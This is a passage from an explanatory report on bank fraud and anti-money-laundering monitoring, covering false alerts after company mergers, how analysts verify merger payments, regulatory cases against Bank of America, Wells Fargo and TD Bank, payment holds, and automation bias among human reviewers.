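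Resetting a customer's baseline after a merger works only if the people who run the monitoring hear about the merger. The Dutch Banking Association describes a move from reviewing customers on fixed dates to reviewing them in response to events. A merger is an obvious trigger for such a review, which could include resetting the baseline.

### When the bank itself merges

The same trouble can affect thousands of customers at once if their bank merges with another and moves them to a new computer system, even if the customers have changed nothing. If the bank copies their balances but not their payment history, each one looks like a new customer who handles large sums from the first day. Meanwhile, the old accounts empty and close. The US list of red flags includes heavy use soon after opening, followed by closure or dormancy, so a careless migration could make both the new and the old accounts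 look suspicious.

The new system can make this worse if it records each transferred balance as an incoming payment, because every account's history then begins with a one-off inflow like the one in the deal month. A company that normally receives £100,000 a month and moves with £2 million in the bank would have a badly inflated baseline for a year.

Losing payee records causes trouble on a larger scale. Suppose the bank moves 50,000 businesses, each with 20 regular payees, and loses the record of whom they have paid before. Over the next few months, the fraud system would treat a million payments as going to new recipients. If it held only 0.5% of them, staff would have to deal with 5,000 held payments while the whole bank was learning a new system.

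New account numbers also affect a company's customers at other banks. These customers receive a message asking them to pay into a different account, as they would in an invoice fraud. Their banks then see a large first payment to an unfamiliar account.

The bank's developers should at least be able to see the disruption in their data. The Dutch Banking Association recommends the Population Stability Index, or PSI, which measures how far the distribution of a model's inputs or scores has moved. The calculation divides the values into ranges and adds up, across the ranges,

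(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the share of accounts with under three months of history rises from 5% to 25%, the index is about 0.37. A common rule of thumb treats anything over 0.25 as a major shift. The association says that crossing such a threshold should start an investigation but does not prove that anything is wrong, since customers' behaviour can change for legitimate reasons. After a migration, investigators may well find that the bank itself caused the shift, much as a branch's cash limit once made ordinary customers look like structurers.

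Turning monitoring down until activity settles would be dangerous. The consultancy PwC's *Strengthen bank fraud and financial crime defenses amid activity surge* advises banks to update their rules and models when money and accounts start moving unusually fast, so that suddenly active accounts cause fewer false positives. It also expects fraudsters to impersonate customers during such periods. Dormant customers are especially vulnerable because the bank may have no voice recording to identify them and may fall back on security questions. It would be safer, before the move, to load several years of payments under the new account numbers, link those numbers to the old ones and test the detectors on the result.

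### How much evidence there is

The false alarms and the blind spot follow from the arithmetic, but documented cases are scarce. Accounts of a bank mistaking a merger for fraud are usually illustrations that name no bank. Eight searches of the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions found no such case. Court rulings or trade publications for corporate treasurers may contain one.

The nearest case is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6022672*, about a company that lost all its directors almost at once. On 20 June 2025, the company asked Santander to change who could operate its account. The company says it had been told to use the wrong form, and the change took until 7 July. Santander's security checks relied on a registered mobile number, but the bank had none for the new signatories. The former director who controlled most of the finances had deleted the banking app and did not answer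 requests for help. The new directors tried telephone banking, and Santander allowed a handful of payments as exceptions. The bank eventually blocked the account because the activity, in the ombudsman's words, "through no-one's fault ended up looking suspicious".

The company estimated its losses at over £100,000. The ombudsman found the block reasonable and told Santander to pay the £250 it had already offered for its mistakes with the form.

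Here the security process probably helped create the suspicious activity. People who couldn't use the normal channel tried other ones, as an intruder would. A company whose old directors leave on the day of a takeover could easily end up in the same position. But the ombudsman does not say why the directors left, so the case shows only what can happen when all the management changes.

A payment company withheld a business's money over a change of legal form, according to Convenience Store, a British retail magazine. Stanley Kydd, who runs a filling station and shop in Northern Ireland, told the magazine that Worldpay, which processes card payments, had withheld 28 days of his payments, more than £150,000. It had discovered that his business changed from a partnership to a limited company in 2009 without telling Worldpay. This is only Kydd's account, and Worldpay may have been worried about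 whom it had a contract with, not about fraud.

The evidence on bank mergers is no better. The software company Teradata cites a failed integration in Britain in 2018 that locked an acquired bank's customers out of their digital accounts for a week, but this was not a case of lost history causing false fraud alerts.

Such cases would rarely become public because SARs are secret, larger companies generally cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman, and a company may never learn why its bank acted. Barclays blocked one company's accounts from 8 to 16 August 2023, apparently over a single incoming payment. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5014114*, the bank had no specific obligation to explain.

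So the lack of cases is little evidence of how often banks misread mergers, and any percentage quoted for it is suspect. A bank could separately count misreadings and alerts that analysts correctly closed by matching the alerts in its own records to the dates of its customers' mergers. It would need the number of alerts those companies triggered in the following year, how many led to blocks or reports, and how many of those the bank later reversed.

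## Checking whether a claimed merger explains the payments

A company can go through a real merger and still make payments that have nothing to do with it. The analyst therefore has to establish that the merger happened and then work out which payments it explains. This is usually second-level work, because most of the evidence is outside the bank. A sensible procedure is:

1. Confirm the merger from a source the customer does not control, such as a company register, a regulatory filing or a court record.
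2. Find out who owns the business now and where the purchase money came from.
3. Get the funds-flow statement, a schedule that lawyers draw up to show who pays whom when a deal completes.
4. Match each payment by amount, date, payer and payee.
5. Confirm any changed bank details by calling a number known from before the change.
6. List what remains unexplained.

### Confirming the merger

To check the packaging company's purchase of a competitor, the analyst should start with the competitor's entry in the company register, which should show a new owner and probably new directors. The buyer's entry may hardly change, but if the lender took security over the buyer's assets, the register will normally show that. Companies listed on a stock exchange have to announce large deals, and some mergers need a court's approval, which leaves a public record.

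Companies file most register entries themselves, so an entry proves only that somebody reported a change. The competitor's ten years of earlier accounts are much harder to fake. The register can also be weeks behind. If it shows nothing in the first week, the analyst should ask for the signed purchase agreement and check again later, without treating the gap as a sign of fraud.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring in June 2026. According to *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, a change of ownership or legal status should trigger a review of the customer. Banks could rely on the customer's own confirmation only if it is good enough for them to judge whether it is authentic and accurate. If a bank cannot get up-to-date information, it could temporarily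 restrict the customer's transactions before ending the relationship. CMS expected the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

### Checking who is behind the deal

Criminals sometimes buy real businesses. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Destabilise* (2025), a British law-enforcement statement, describes a money-laundering network that bought a bank in Kyrgyzstan. A company linked to George Rossi, who headed part of the network, acquired 75% of Keremet Bank on Christmas Day 2024. The agency says Keremet later facilitated cross-border payments for a Russian state-owned bank that supported arms-industry companies. An analyst could have confirmed that Keremet had changed hands without learning whether those payments were legitimate.

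The owners named on a register may not be the real ones. The FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) found nominees, people who lend their names to hide an owner, in a large majority of its case studies. (FATF sets international anti-money-laundering standards, and the Egmont Group is a network of financial intelligence units.) Those cases all involved concealed ownership, so nominees are surely much rarer in ordinary deals.

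It therefore helps to ask where the purchase money came from. The packaging company borrowed it, so the analyst should look at the lender. A well-known bank will have made its own checks on the borrower. An obscure foreign company is a more worrying lender, because a launderer can lend criminal money to a business he controls and call it acquisition finance.

The analyst can also check the price against the competitor's sales. Its receipts averaged £350,000 a month, so £6.4 million is about 18 months of sales, which is believable for a profitable business. If the price had been £40 million, the analyst would want to know why the seller was getting so much.

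### Matching the payments

The customer can supply the funds-flow statement, but a copy from the solicitor who handled the completion is better evidence. The solicitor will need the customer's permission to share it. The analyst should find the solicitor's phone number in the profession's public register, not in the customer's email.

Suppose the deal completed on 5 May and the packaging company's account shows these payments:

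| Date | Payment | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | £6.4m in from the lender | Loan agreement and funds-flow statement, with the same lender, date and amount | Explained |
| 5 May | £6.4m out to the solicitor's escrow account | Funds-flow statement, and a call to the solicitor to confirm the account | Explained |
| 12 May | £0.9m in from the competitor | Competitor's final bank statement, and the register entry for its new owner | Explained |
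| All month | £0.4m in from sales | Usual customers and amounts | Explained without the merger |
| 14 May | £240,000 out to a consultancy | None | Unexplained |

All four details matter. If £6.4 million had arrived on the right day from a different lender, the analyst would still have to find out who that lender was. The £0.9 million came a week after completion and may not be on the funds-flow statement, so the competitor's bank statement is useful. The packaging company's bank cannot see what happened to the £6.4 million after it reached the solicitor, and only the solicitor's records can show that the seller received it.

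The analyst has now explained all £7.7 million of the receipts that raised the alert, and could easily close the alert without looking at the £240,000.

### Confirming changed bank details

A supposed merger or restructuring gives a fraudster an excuse to ask for secrecy and a quick payment to an unfamiliar account. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a March 2025 case in which someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted its finance director about a supposed restructuring of the regional business. A fake lawyer had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The director then joined a video call with a deepfake of the chief executive, and the next day sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a money mule's account.

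He realised it was a scam only when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. He told HSBC, which told the police, and by the following day the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong had secured nearly all the money.

A routine call from the bank might not have stopped this payment, because the finance director would have confirmed that he had made it, and the non-disclosure agreement gave him a reason to say no more. The bank would have had a better chance if it had asked to speak to a second director or to see a deal document that named the payee.

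Fraud is harder to spot when the merger is real. Synovus' *Behind the Deal*, an article by the US bank's head of fraud, warns that criminals watch announcements and regulatory filings for signs of a deal. They may then send payment instructions that refer to it, or tell customers that a company has changed its bank account. An email that describes the merger accurately may therefore still give a criminal's account number.

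*Liability When Stockholder's Merger Consideration is Paid to Hackers*, by Weinstein, Mangino and Yim, describes a Delaware lawsuit over a genuine $130 million merger. Hackers intercepted a law firm's emails with two shareholders who were due money for their shares. Posing as the shareholders, they asked for the money to be sent to a bank in Hong Kong instead of one in Utah. A week later they asked for the payment to be made out to a furniture trading company.

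The payment agent noticed that a name change required a guarantee of the shareholder's signature, which was missing. According to the lawsuit, it offered the buyer three solutions, one of which was to change the name on the payment schedule. With a deadline approaching, the buyer chose that one, and the agent paid the hackers.

By then the payment matched the schedule. An analyst who receives a funds-flow statement should therefore ask whether anyone changed it shortly before completion, and why. Weinstein and colleagues suggest that the warning signs arguably justified phoning the shareholders.

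The call should go to a number that the payer had before the request arrived. In one case described by the US Department of Justice, a false notice of new bank details came from a domain name one letter different from the real one, and the victim sent over a million dollars. In another, criminals got into a small business's own email account, used it to tell a customer that the business had changed banks, and took more than $182,000. A customer who replied to such an email to check it might well have been writing to the criminals.

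A phone number added to the file last week is no safer than one in the email. After a takeover, the bank's old contacts at the company may have left, so the bank may have to go through the solicitor or the company's long-standing switchboard number.

### Why a genuine merger does not clear the last payment

The merger explains the loan and the competitor's cash well, because a merger of this kind would produce both. It gives no particular reason to expect a £240,000 payment to a consultancy. That payment may be an adviser's fee that came too late for the funds-flow statement, a false invoice from someone who had read about the deal, or a director taking money out of the company. All of these can happen during a genuine merger, so further proof of the merger won't help the analyst choose between them.

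The analyst needs evidence about the payment itself, such as an engagement letter from before the deal, proof of the work, and the names of the consultancy's owners. If a director's brother owns the consultancy and nobody can describe what it did, the analyst should escalate. The bank should ask soon, because the money may still be recoverable if the invoice is false.

The £240,000 is worth checking even though it is only about 3% of the month's receipts, because a payment is easier to hide in a busy month.

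In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, Goldman Sachs admitted its part in a bribery scheme around 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company. In 2012, Goldman arranged a bond that raised $1.75 billion for 1MDB, partly to buy an energy company. The acquisition was real, but it accounted for only $822 million of that sum.

On 22 May 2012, Goldman had about $907 million of the proceeds sent to a 1MDB subsidiary. The same day, about $577 million went from the subsidiary to the account of a British Virgin Islands company whose name resembled that of Aabar, an Abu Dhabi state-owned investor with a genuine role in the deal. Two Abu Dhabi officials were signatories on the account, and Low Taek Jho, a Malaysian intermediary, controlled it. An analyst who compared only the names could easily have accepted the payment. Checking the country of registration would have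 shown that the recipient was not the real Aabar, which was an Abu Dhabi company.

Goldman's control staff suspected that Low was involved. They had already rejected him as a client because of doubts about the source of his wealth. But they accepted the deal team's denials without searching its emails, although they had searched emails in other deals. They also failed to check how 1MDB had used the money.

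Within months 1MDB wanted another $1.75 billion, although it had not used all the money from the first bond and its next acquisition would cost far less. About $790 million of the new money went to the same shell company. The US Department of Justice says more than $2.7 billion was diverted from three bonds in total.

Goldman was arranging bonds, not reviewing alerts, so its work is only loosely comparable to an analyst's. But when a customer is on its second or third deal, an analyst could also ask where the money from the last one went.

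### Preventing the alert

The bank can avoid some of these alerts if it learns of the merger in time. The relationship manager, the employee who looks after the company, may hear about a deal months ahead, especially if the bank is lending the money for it. Advance notice lets the bank collect documents before any payment arrives. But the notice may not reach the system that holds payments, as Virgin Money's customer found. If either company is listed, the manager may also have to keep the deal confidential until it is announced.

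The larger risk is that the bank treats the manager's word as proof. The manager usually repeats what the customer said and has a reason to keep the customer happy. Goldman's control staff made a similar mistake when they relied on the deal team. Someone outside the relationship should confirm the merger.

A feed from the company register or the news does not depend on the customer, and it covers companies that never think to tell their bank about a merger. But register entries often appear after the money has moved, and small private deals rarely make the news, so a feed is more useful for closing an alert quickly than for preventing one. It also contains little about individual payments. A bank that cleared a company's whole month of payments because of a register entry would have cleared the £240,000 as well.

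A temporary expected-activity note is more precise. It tells the monitoring system which payments to expect, from whom and until when. For the packaging company, the note could cover:

- one receipt of £6.4 million from the named lender
- one payment of £6.4 million to the solicitor's confirmed account
- one receipt of up to £1 million from the competitor's account.

It would expire on 31 May. The £240,000 falls outside the note, so the detectors would treat it like any other payment.

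A loose note would be dangerous. If it allowed "merger-related receipts" of up to £7.7 million a month for three months, £23.1 million could arrive without an alert. The deal accounts for £7.3 million of that and ordinary sales for about £1.9 million, so almost £14 million could come from anyone. A new baseline is a better way to handle the company's larger sales after the merger than renewing the note every few months, because it doesn't exempt unfamiliar payers from alerts.

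Even a narrow note should leave sanctions screening and the checks on changed bank details running. AMLA's draft guidelines would let banks close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk. A note that applied only to payments exactly matching the ones it named would probably meet that standard, but one that closed every alert on the company would be hard to defend.

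Blanket suppression turns off all alerts for a customer, so it stops real alarms as well as false ones. People also forget to turn monitoring back on. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2022) describes how Danske Bank left whole categories of customers at its Irish branch out of automated monitoring, including some it rated as high risk. Data filters dating from 2005 caused the gap, which was unrelated to mergers.

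Danske's internal auditors found the problem in May 2015, but the bank did not tell the Irish branch and did not finish correcting the filters until March 2019. Over most of that period, an estimated 348,321 transactions, about one in forty at the branch, went through without monitoring. The central bank fined Danske €1.82 million. A later review found a very low risk of suspicious transactions among those it examined, so the filters may have done little harm, though Danske could not have known that while they were in use.

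The expected-activity note is the best of these methods if the bank has confirmed the merger and can name the payments in advance. The relationship manager and the register can supply much of the information for it. When the bank hears nothing beforehand, it is safer to let the alert fire and have an analyst check the payments.

### What the closure note should record

Once the £240,000 has its own case, the analyst can close the alert on the receipts. If the bank's software cannot separate the two, the alert should stay open. The closure note might contain:

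| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the alert | May receipts of £7.7m, against a usual £0.4m |
| Event | Purchase of the competitor, completed on 5 May |
| Independent source | Competitor's entry in the company register on 27 May, with the customer as owner |
| Documents | Funds-flow statement from the solicitor, loan agreement, competitor's final bank statement |
| Payments explained | £6.4m in, £6.4m out and £0.9m in, matched on amount, date, payer and payee |
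| Owners and funding | No change in the customer's own shareholders; loan from a UK bank |
| Bank details | Escrow account confirmed in a call to the solicitor on 28 May, using the number in the profession's register |
| Unexplained | £240,000 to a consultancy on 14 May, with the number of the new case |
| Not seen | Proof that the seller received the purchase money |
| Follow-up | New baseline from June |
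| Decision | Analyst's name, date and reason code |

The reason code should apply only to the payments that the analyst matched. Applying "confirmed merger" to the whole month would mark the £240,000 as legitimate, and a model could later learn from that incorrect label. The label could also mislead the next analyst, who will need to know whether anyone explained the consultancy's first invoice if a second arrives in August.

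## What happened when human review was removed or starved

US regulators have penalised banks both for letting software decide cases that their reviewers couldn't keep up with and for letting those cases pile up. In 2020 Bank of America stopped investigating many fraud claims and let a filter reject them, which cut innocent people off from their unemployment benefits. TD Bank kept its human reviewers but had too few of them for years and left most of its transactions unmonitored, and criminals moved money through its accounts.

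Most of the detail comes from consent orders, which are settlements. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the findings about its filter, and TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the US Department of Justice.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America ran prepaid cards that paid out unemployment benefits for 12 states. Cardholders who noticed a transaction they had not made could file a claim, and the law required the bank to investigate. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), staff might compare the transaction's location with the customer's address, look at cash-machine camera footage or contact the customer.

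Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and many were false. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* says that a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits and then filed claims to get more money. Identity thieves were also stealing from genuine cardholders, so the bank could neither pay nor refuse every claim.

On 28 September 2020 the bank switched to an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the account without investigating further. The filter screened claims filed by customers rather than monitoring transactions. The order does not list the indicators or describe the filter as machine learning, and the CFPB calls the filter "a simple set of flags".

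Because the filter rejects a claim that matches any one indicator, the indicators' errors add up. If each of the three indicators wrongly matched 5% of honest claims, independently of the others, the filter would reject about 14% of honest claims.

Until 8 June 2021, the bank relied on the filter alone for claims that matched it, which came from over 100,000 cardholders. It rejected about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counts as wrongly refused. The order does not include the number of false claims the filter correctly rejected, so these figures are not enough to calculate its precision.

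The bank also applied the filter, a checklist, to claims it had already investigated and paid, even though those investigations could draw on far more information. On that basis it reversed more than 11,000 permanent credits to Californian cardholders, some of whom had filed their claims as early as April. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the cardholder asked.

### Customers who could not reach a person

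Cardholders with a frozen account could not withdraw their benefits, and the bank refused new payments into the account. Some went months without the money. According to the CFPB, the consequences included missed bills, evictions, foreclosures and repossessed cars.

In California, the letter rejecting a claim did not mention the freeze. From December the bank sent a second letter about the freeze several days later, but some customers never got one. To regain access, customers generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department rather than to the bank. In July 2020 that department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls per employee. In August it resolved 1% of its calls. The bank met the department dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter.

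The bank made an exception for customers whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal-aid group or the media. Other customers had to keep phoning. Fewer than 300 agents took claims from cardholders nationwide through September 2020, and callers waited an average of nearly two hours in May and June.

On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks. A block also stopped every transaction, but customers could lift it by proving their identity. This was an improvement because they could regain access to the money still in their accounts. However, the filter went on rejecting claims for money that customers said had been stolen for almost three more months.

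In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined it $125 million. The CFPB also ordered redress that it expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Its order bars the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account solely because of an automated filter. The bank must consider all the relevant information, let California customers verify their identity at branches and provide enough staff. These terms cover only the bank's unemployment-benefit cards.

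The OCC has since ended its order, according to Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (June 2026). The CFPB's order runs for at least five years, to July 2027, and the bureau's case page, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), lists no early termination.

### Could people have reviewed the claims?

In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that deciding which accounts were fraudulent would "require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank therefore knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes.

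A rough estimate helps to judge whether the workload was "unmanageable". If a proper investigation takes two hours, the 188,000 wrongly refused claims would have needed 376,000 hours, or about 375 analysts for the eight months the filter ran. At $60 an hour, that is about $23 million. The bank would also have had to investigate the false claims. If these made the total five times as large, it would have needed almost 1,900 analysts and about $113 million, or half the penalties.

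So the bank could probably have afforded the work, but it may well have been unable to find and train 1,900 people within weeks of a surge. That is a good reason to take longer over claims, but not to reject them.

US law normally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a claim. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount, and up to 90 for some types of transaction. The credit shifts the cost of the delay to the bank from the customer, who would bear it under a freeze. Crediting everyone in 2020 would have paid some criminals, so the bank had reason to check identities first, but it could have started with the kind of block it introduced in March.

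In the summer of 2020, U.S. Bank also made benefit recipients verify their identities before it would unfreeze their accounts. In December 2023, the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $20.7 million, Banking Dive reports. The bank defended the freeze as an anti-fraud measure after a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute. The CFPB ended the order on 18 September 2025, after the bank had paid its penalty and the required redress, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). Offering identity verification is therefore not enough if customers lose access to their money while they wait to be verified.

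### Wells Fargo froze everything over one deposit

Wells Fargo's case shows that human review does not help much if the only available response is too severe. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank covers freezes from at least 2011 to October 2016. A system flagged accounts for employee review when they might have received a fraudulent deposit. If the bank believed the deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

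In a press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" for the freezes, but according to the order, employees were supposed to review what the system flagged. The order does not specify how carefully they did so. Even a reviewer who correctly identified a bad deposit would have frozen the customer's wages along with it.

More than one million Wells Fargo customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed their accounts and returned the funds. The bank agreed to pay them over $160 million, or very roughly $160 each. The often-quoted total of $3.7 billion also covers car loans, mortgages and other charges. Wells Fargo could have held only the suspect deposit, and later began doing so when that was enough to prevent further fraud.

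| Restraint | What the customer cannot use | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on one deposit | The suspect deposit | The bank clears or rejects the deposit |
| Bank of America's block | The card | The customer proves their identity to the bank |
| Bank of America's freeze in California | The card and any new benefits | The customer generally has to go through the state agency |
| Wells Fargo's freeze | All the customer's accounts | The bank closes the accounts and returns the money |

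The order required Wells Fargo to use a hold or another lesser restraint when that was reasonable and sufficient to prevent further fraud. It still allowed full blocks where the bank needed them. If an intruder controls an account, for instance, holding one payment leaves the rest of the money exposed. But the packaging company had one unexplained £240,000 payment in the middle of a genuine merger, and a bank worried about fraud could have held that payment and let the company pay its staff.

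The order no longer applies. Wells Fargo (2025) announced its termination on 28 January 2025.

### TD Bank let alerts pile up

A bank can block too many innocent customers and miss too much crime at the same time. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), Bank of America admitted violating the Bank Secrecy Act between 2018 and 2025, which includes every month that its filter was rejecting claims. The U.S. Treasury put the penalties at more than $1.21 billion.

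TD Bank's American business, the tenth-largest bank in the country, is a clearer example of understaffing weakening review. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank's anti-money-laundering managers listed working within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. Spending on this work stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank grew.

In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported that it was short by more than a dozen people, but recommended waiting before hiring. In 2018 the unit had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts. It handled fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits and left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. At 30 minutes each, 70,000 alerts would take 35,000 hours to clear, or about two years for a dozen extra analysts, even if no new alerts arrived.

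In 2019 a senior executive asked whether the programme had enough resources. The global head of anti-money-laundering work replied, in part, by proposing to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". This would have made the backlog look better, because an alert that an analyst closes after a quick glance still counts as reviewed. The bank also hired contractors, whose work some employees called "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent".

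More hiring and overtime brought the backlog under control in 2020, but the delay had moved to account closures. As analysts worked through the alerts, they requested more closures. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed all such requests for retail customers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion.

An Ecuador-based brokerage firm had over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. In October 2018, investigators asked the bank to close the firm's accounts. The firm could still use them without restriction until July 2019, even though the bank was filing suspicious activity reports about it.

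TD Bank had no process for limiting what such customers could do before it closed their accounts, so the accounts stayed fully open until then. FinCEN points out that closer monitoring or restrictions on certain products can sometimes reduce the risk without closing an account. TD Bank needed an intermediate restriction, and so did Wells Fargo, which had relied on full freezes when a hold would have been enough.

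### What nobody was looking at

The backlog understated the problem because most of TD Bank's activity could not raise an alert. The US Department of Justice found that 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Most of that money was surely legitimate. According to FinCEN, the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, though that figure covers only those the authorities know about.

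TD Bank paused changes to its detection rules while it upgraded its software, which ran from late 2016 to the end of 2019. It then decided to replace the system and added no new rules to the old one for four years. At one point it rejected a request for more computer memory because of the cost. Better detection would have sent more alerts to a review team that was often behind, so the bank needed to pay for both detection and review.

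In one case an analyst did notice the warning signs. In 2020 a New York-area company supposedly in the clothing trade handled between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, during a pandemic that hurt many cash businesses. The analyst highlighted this in a report to the officer in charge of compliance, whose only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. The Department of Justice later charged a man associated with the company over his part in a conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transfer business. The analyst had no power to make anyone act on the finding, and nobody checked that managers were reading the reports.

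The bank also processed more than $300 million for an alleged property investment fraud between 2018 and 2023. It began filing SARs only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and those early reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. Nearly half of the transactions involved cheques, which the bank did not monitor properly.

TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), including a $450 million penalty described in the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, after managers had for years treated such hiring as unaffordable.

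### Alerts that software closed or ranked too low

Automatic closure can hide a shortage of reviewers, because it leaves no backlog for managers to see. Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York bank that processes payments for other firms, had an automated triage system that "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", according to an OCC order summarised in Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). Some of the closed alerts should have gone to a person, and the OCC also criticised the bank's weak staffing.

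American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that the bank's payments business had grown rapidly since 2020 without controls to match. The bank also hadn't tuned its alert thresholds to that business, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and says its repairs are well under way.

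The order is a warning about automatic closure because the system closed some alerts that needed escalation at a bank whose risks had changed. It is not a case against the practice in general. Most alerts are false, so a high closure rate is weak evidence of a fault.

The brokerage Merrill Lynch used software from its parent, Bank of America, that combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Between April 2020 and September 2024, Merrill investigated groups for possible suspicious activity reports (SARs) only if they scored 20 or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the groups could include referrals from employees as well as automated alerts. A low score may therefore have kept an employee's suspicion from reaching an investigator. Merrill accepted the $7.5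 million fine without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

### Slowing payments so that people can check them

Fraud reviewers often have only minutes to stop a payment, and more staff cannot help once the money has left. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, say banks should deliberately slow risky payments. Fraudsters who impersonate executives can obtain a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They argue that the time available to respond now matters more than a small gain in a model's accuracy.

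One proposal is to mark a payment yellow or red if its size, speed or recipient is unusual. Staff would then phone the requester on a number already on file and record the result before releasing the money. The call would add about three minutes, though some large, legitimate payments might take 15 to 20 minutes instead of a few. Disagreement between models could also trigger a check, because models trained on the same history tend to miss the same new fraud.

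The strongest argument for a short hold is that it barely delays an innocent customer. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments for 20 minutes each and 900 turn out to be legitimate. The customers behind those 900 payments wait a total of 300 hours. A single customer whose account Wells Fargo froze for two weeks waited 336 hours. A rather inaccurate detector can therefore be tolerable if each mistake delays a payment by only 20 minutes.

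The evidence that delay reduces fraud is thin. Jagtiani and colleagues cite Britain, where the number of scams that trick people into sending money fell by 20% in 2024 after banks invested in detection and intervention. But losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss per case rose by about 22%. Banks may have stopped mostly small scams, and the figures do not separate the effect of delay from that of the banks' other measures. Their 90-day plan is for a hypothetical bank, and they expect fraud operations to cost 10–15% more in the first six to 12 months.

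A phone call also fails if the fraudster has already persuaded the customer to defend the payment. A hold is useful only if someone is free to review it. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments an hour, each needing three minutes of a reviewer's time. Six reviewers can handle 120 an hour. If a surge brings 300 an hour, the queue grows by 180 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 1,440 payments are waiting, and the last customer in the queue must wait another 12 staffed hours for a review that was meant to cause only a short delay.

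The bank then has to add reviewers, hold fewer payments or let customers clear some of the holds themselves. It should decide in advance which to do, because each takes preparation. Staff from other departments can help only if they already have training and access to the systems. Releasing small payments to long-standing payees frees reviewers for large payments to new ones, but the bank needs to have tested the cutoffs beforehand. Releasing every hold when its time runs out would be unwise, since criminals could fill the queue and wait for their payments to go through.

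Letting customers clear a hold works best when the bank is unsure who they are. Customers need to know about the hold, have a secure way to prove their identity and be able to reach a person if that fails. Bank of America took almost six months to replace its freezes with blocks that customers could lift. A bank that builds and tests such a process before a surge can use it from the first day.

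## Measuring whether the reviewers get it right

Even when a bank has enough analysts, they can make bad decisions. They may accept the software's output without checking it, close alerts out of habit, escalate to protect themselves, or treat similar customers differently. Managers rarely find out who was right because most laundering is never detected, so the bank has to test its reviewers deliberately.

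### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to a summary of the research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. An analyst might close the packaging company's alert because a draft recommends it, or overlook the £240,000 consultancy payment because the draft leaves it out.

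American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, from June 2026, reports a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%) and a skills gap (21%). The survey measures concern, not how often reviewers make mistakes. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the newspaper that the risk of automation bias grows as a system becomes more accurate, because people stop paying attention when they almost never find a mistake.

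Experiments in other fields support the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as did people who thought well of AI. Reminding reviewers that they are responsible may not be enough, since such reminders did not help in a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

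A tool can improve people's accuracy even when it causes automation bias. BrainFacts also describes 40 clinicians whose accuracy in finding knee injuries on scans rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, although researchers blamed automation bias for almost half of the remaining mistakes. People can also trust a system too little. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see an AI system's score but did worse than the system alone. They sometimes overrode it even when its confidence was 95%.

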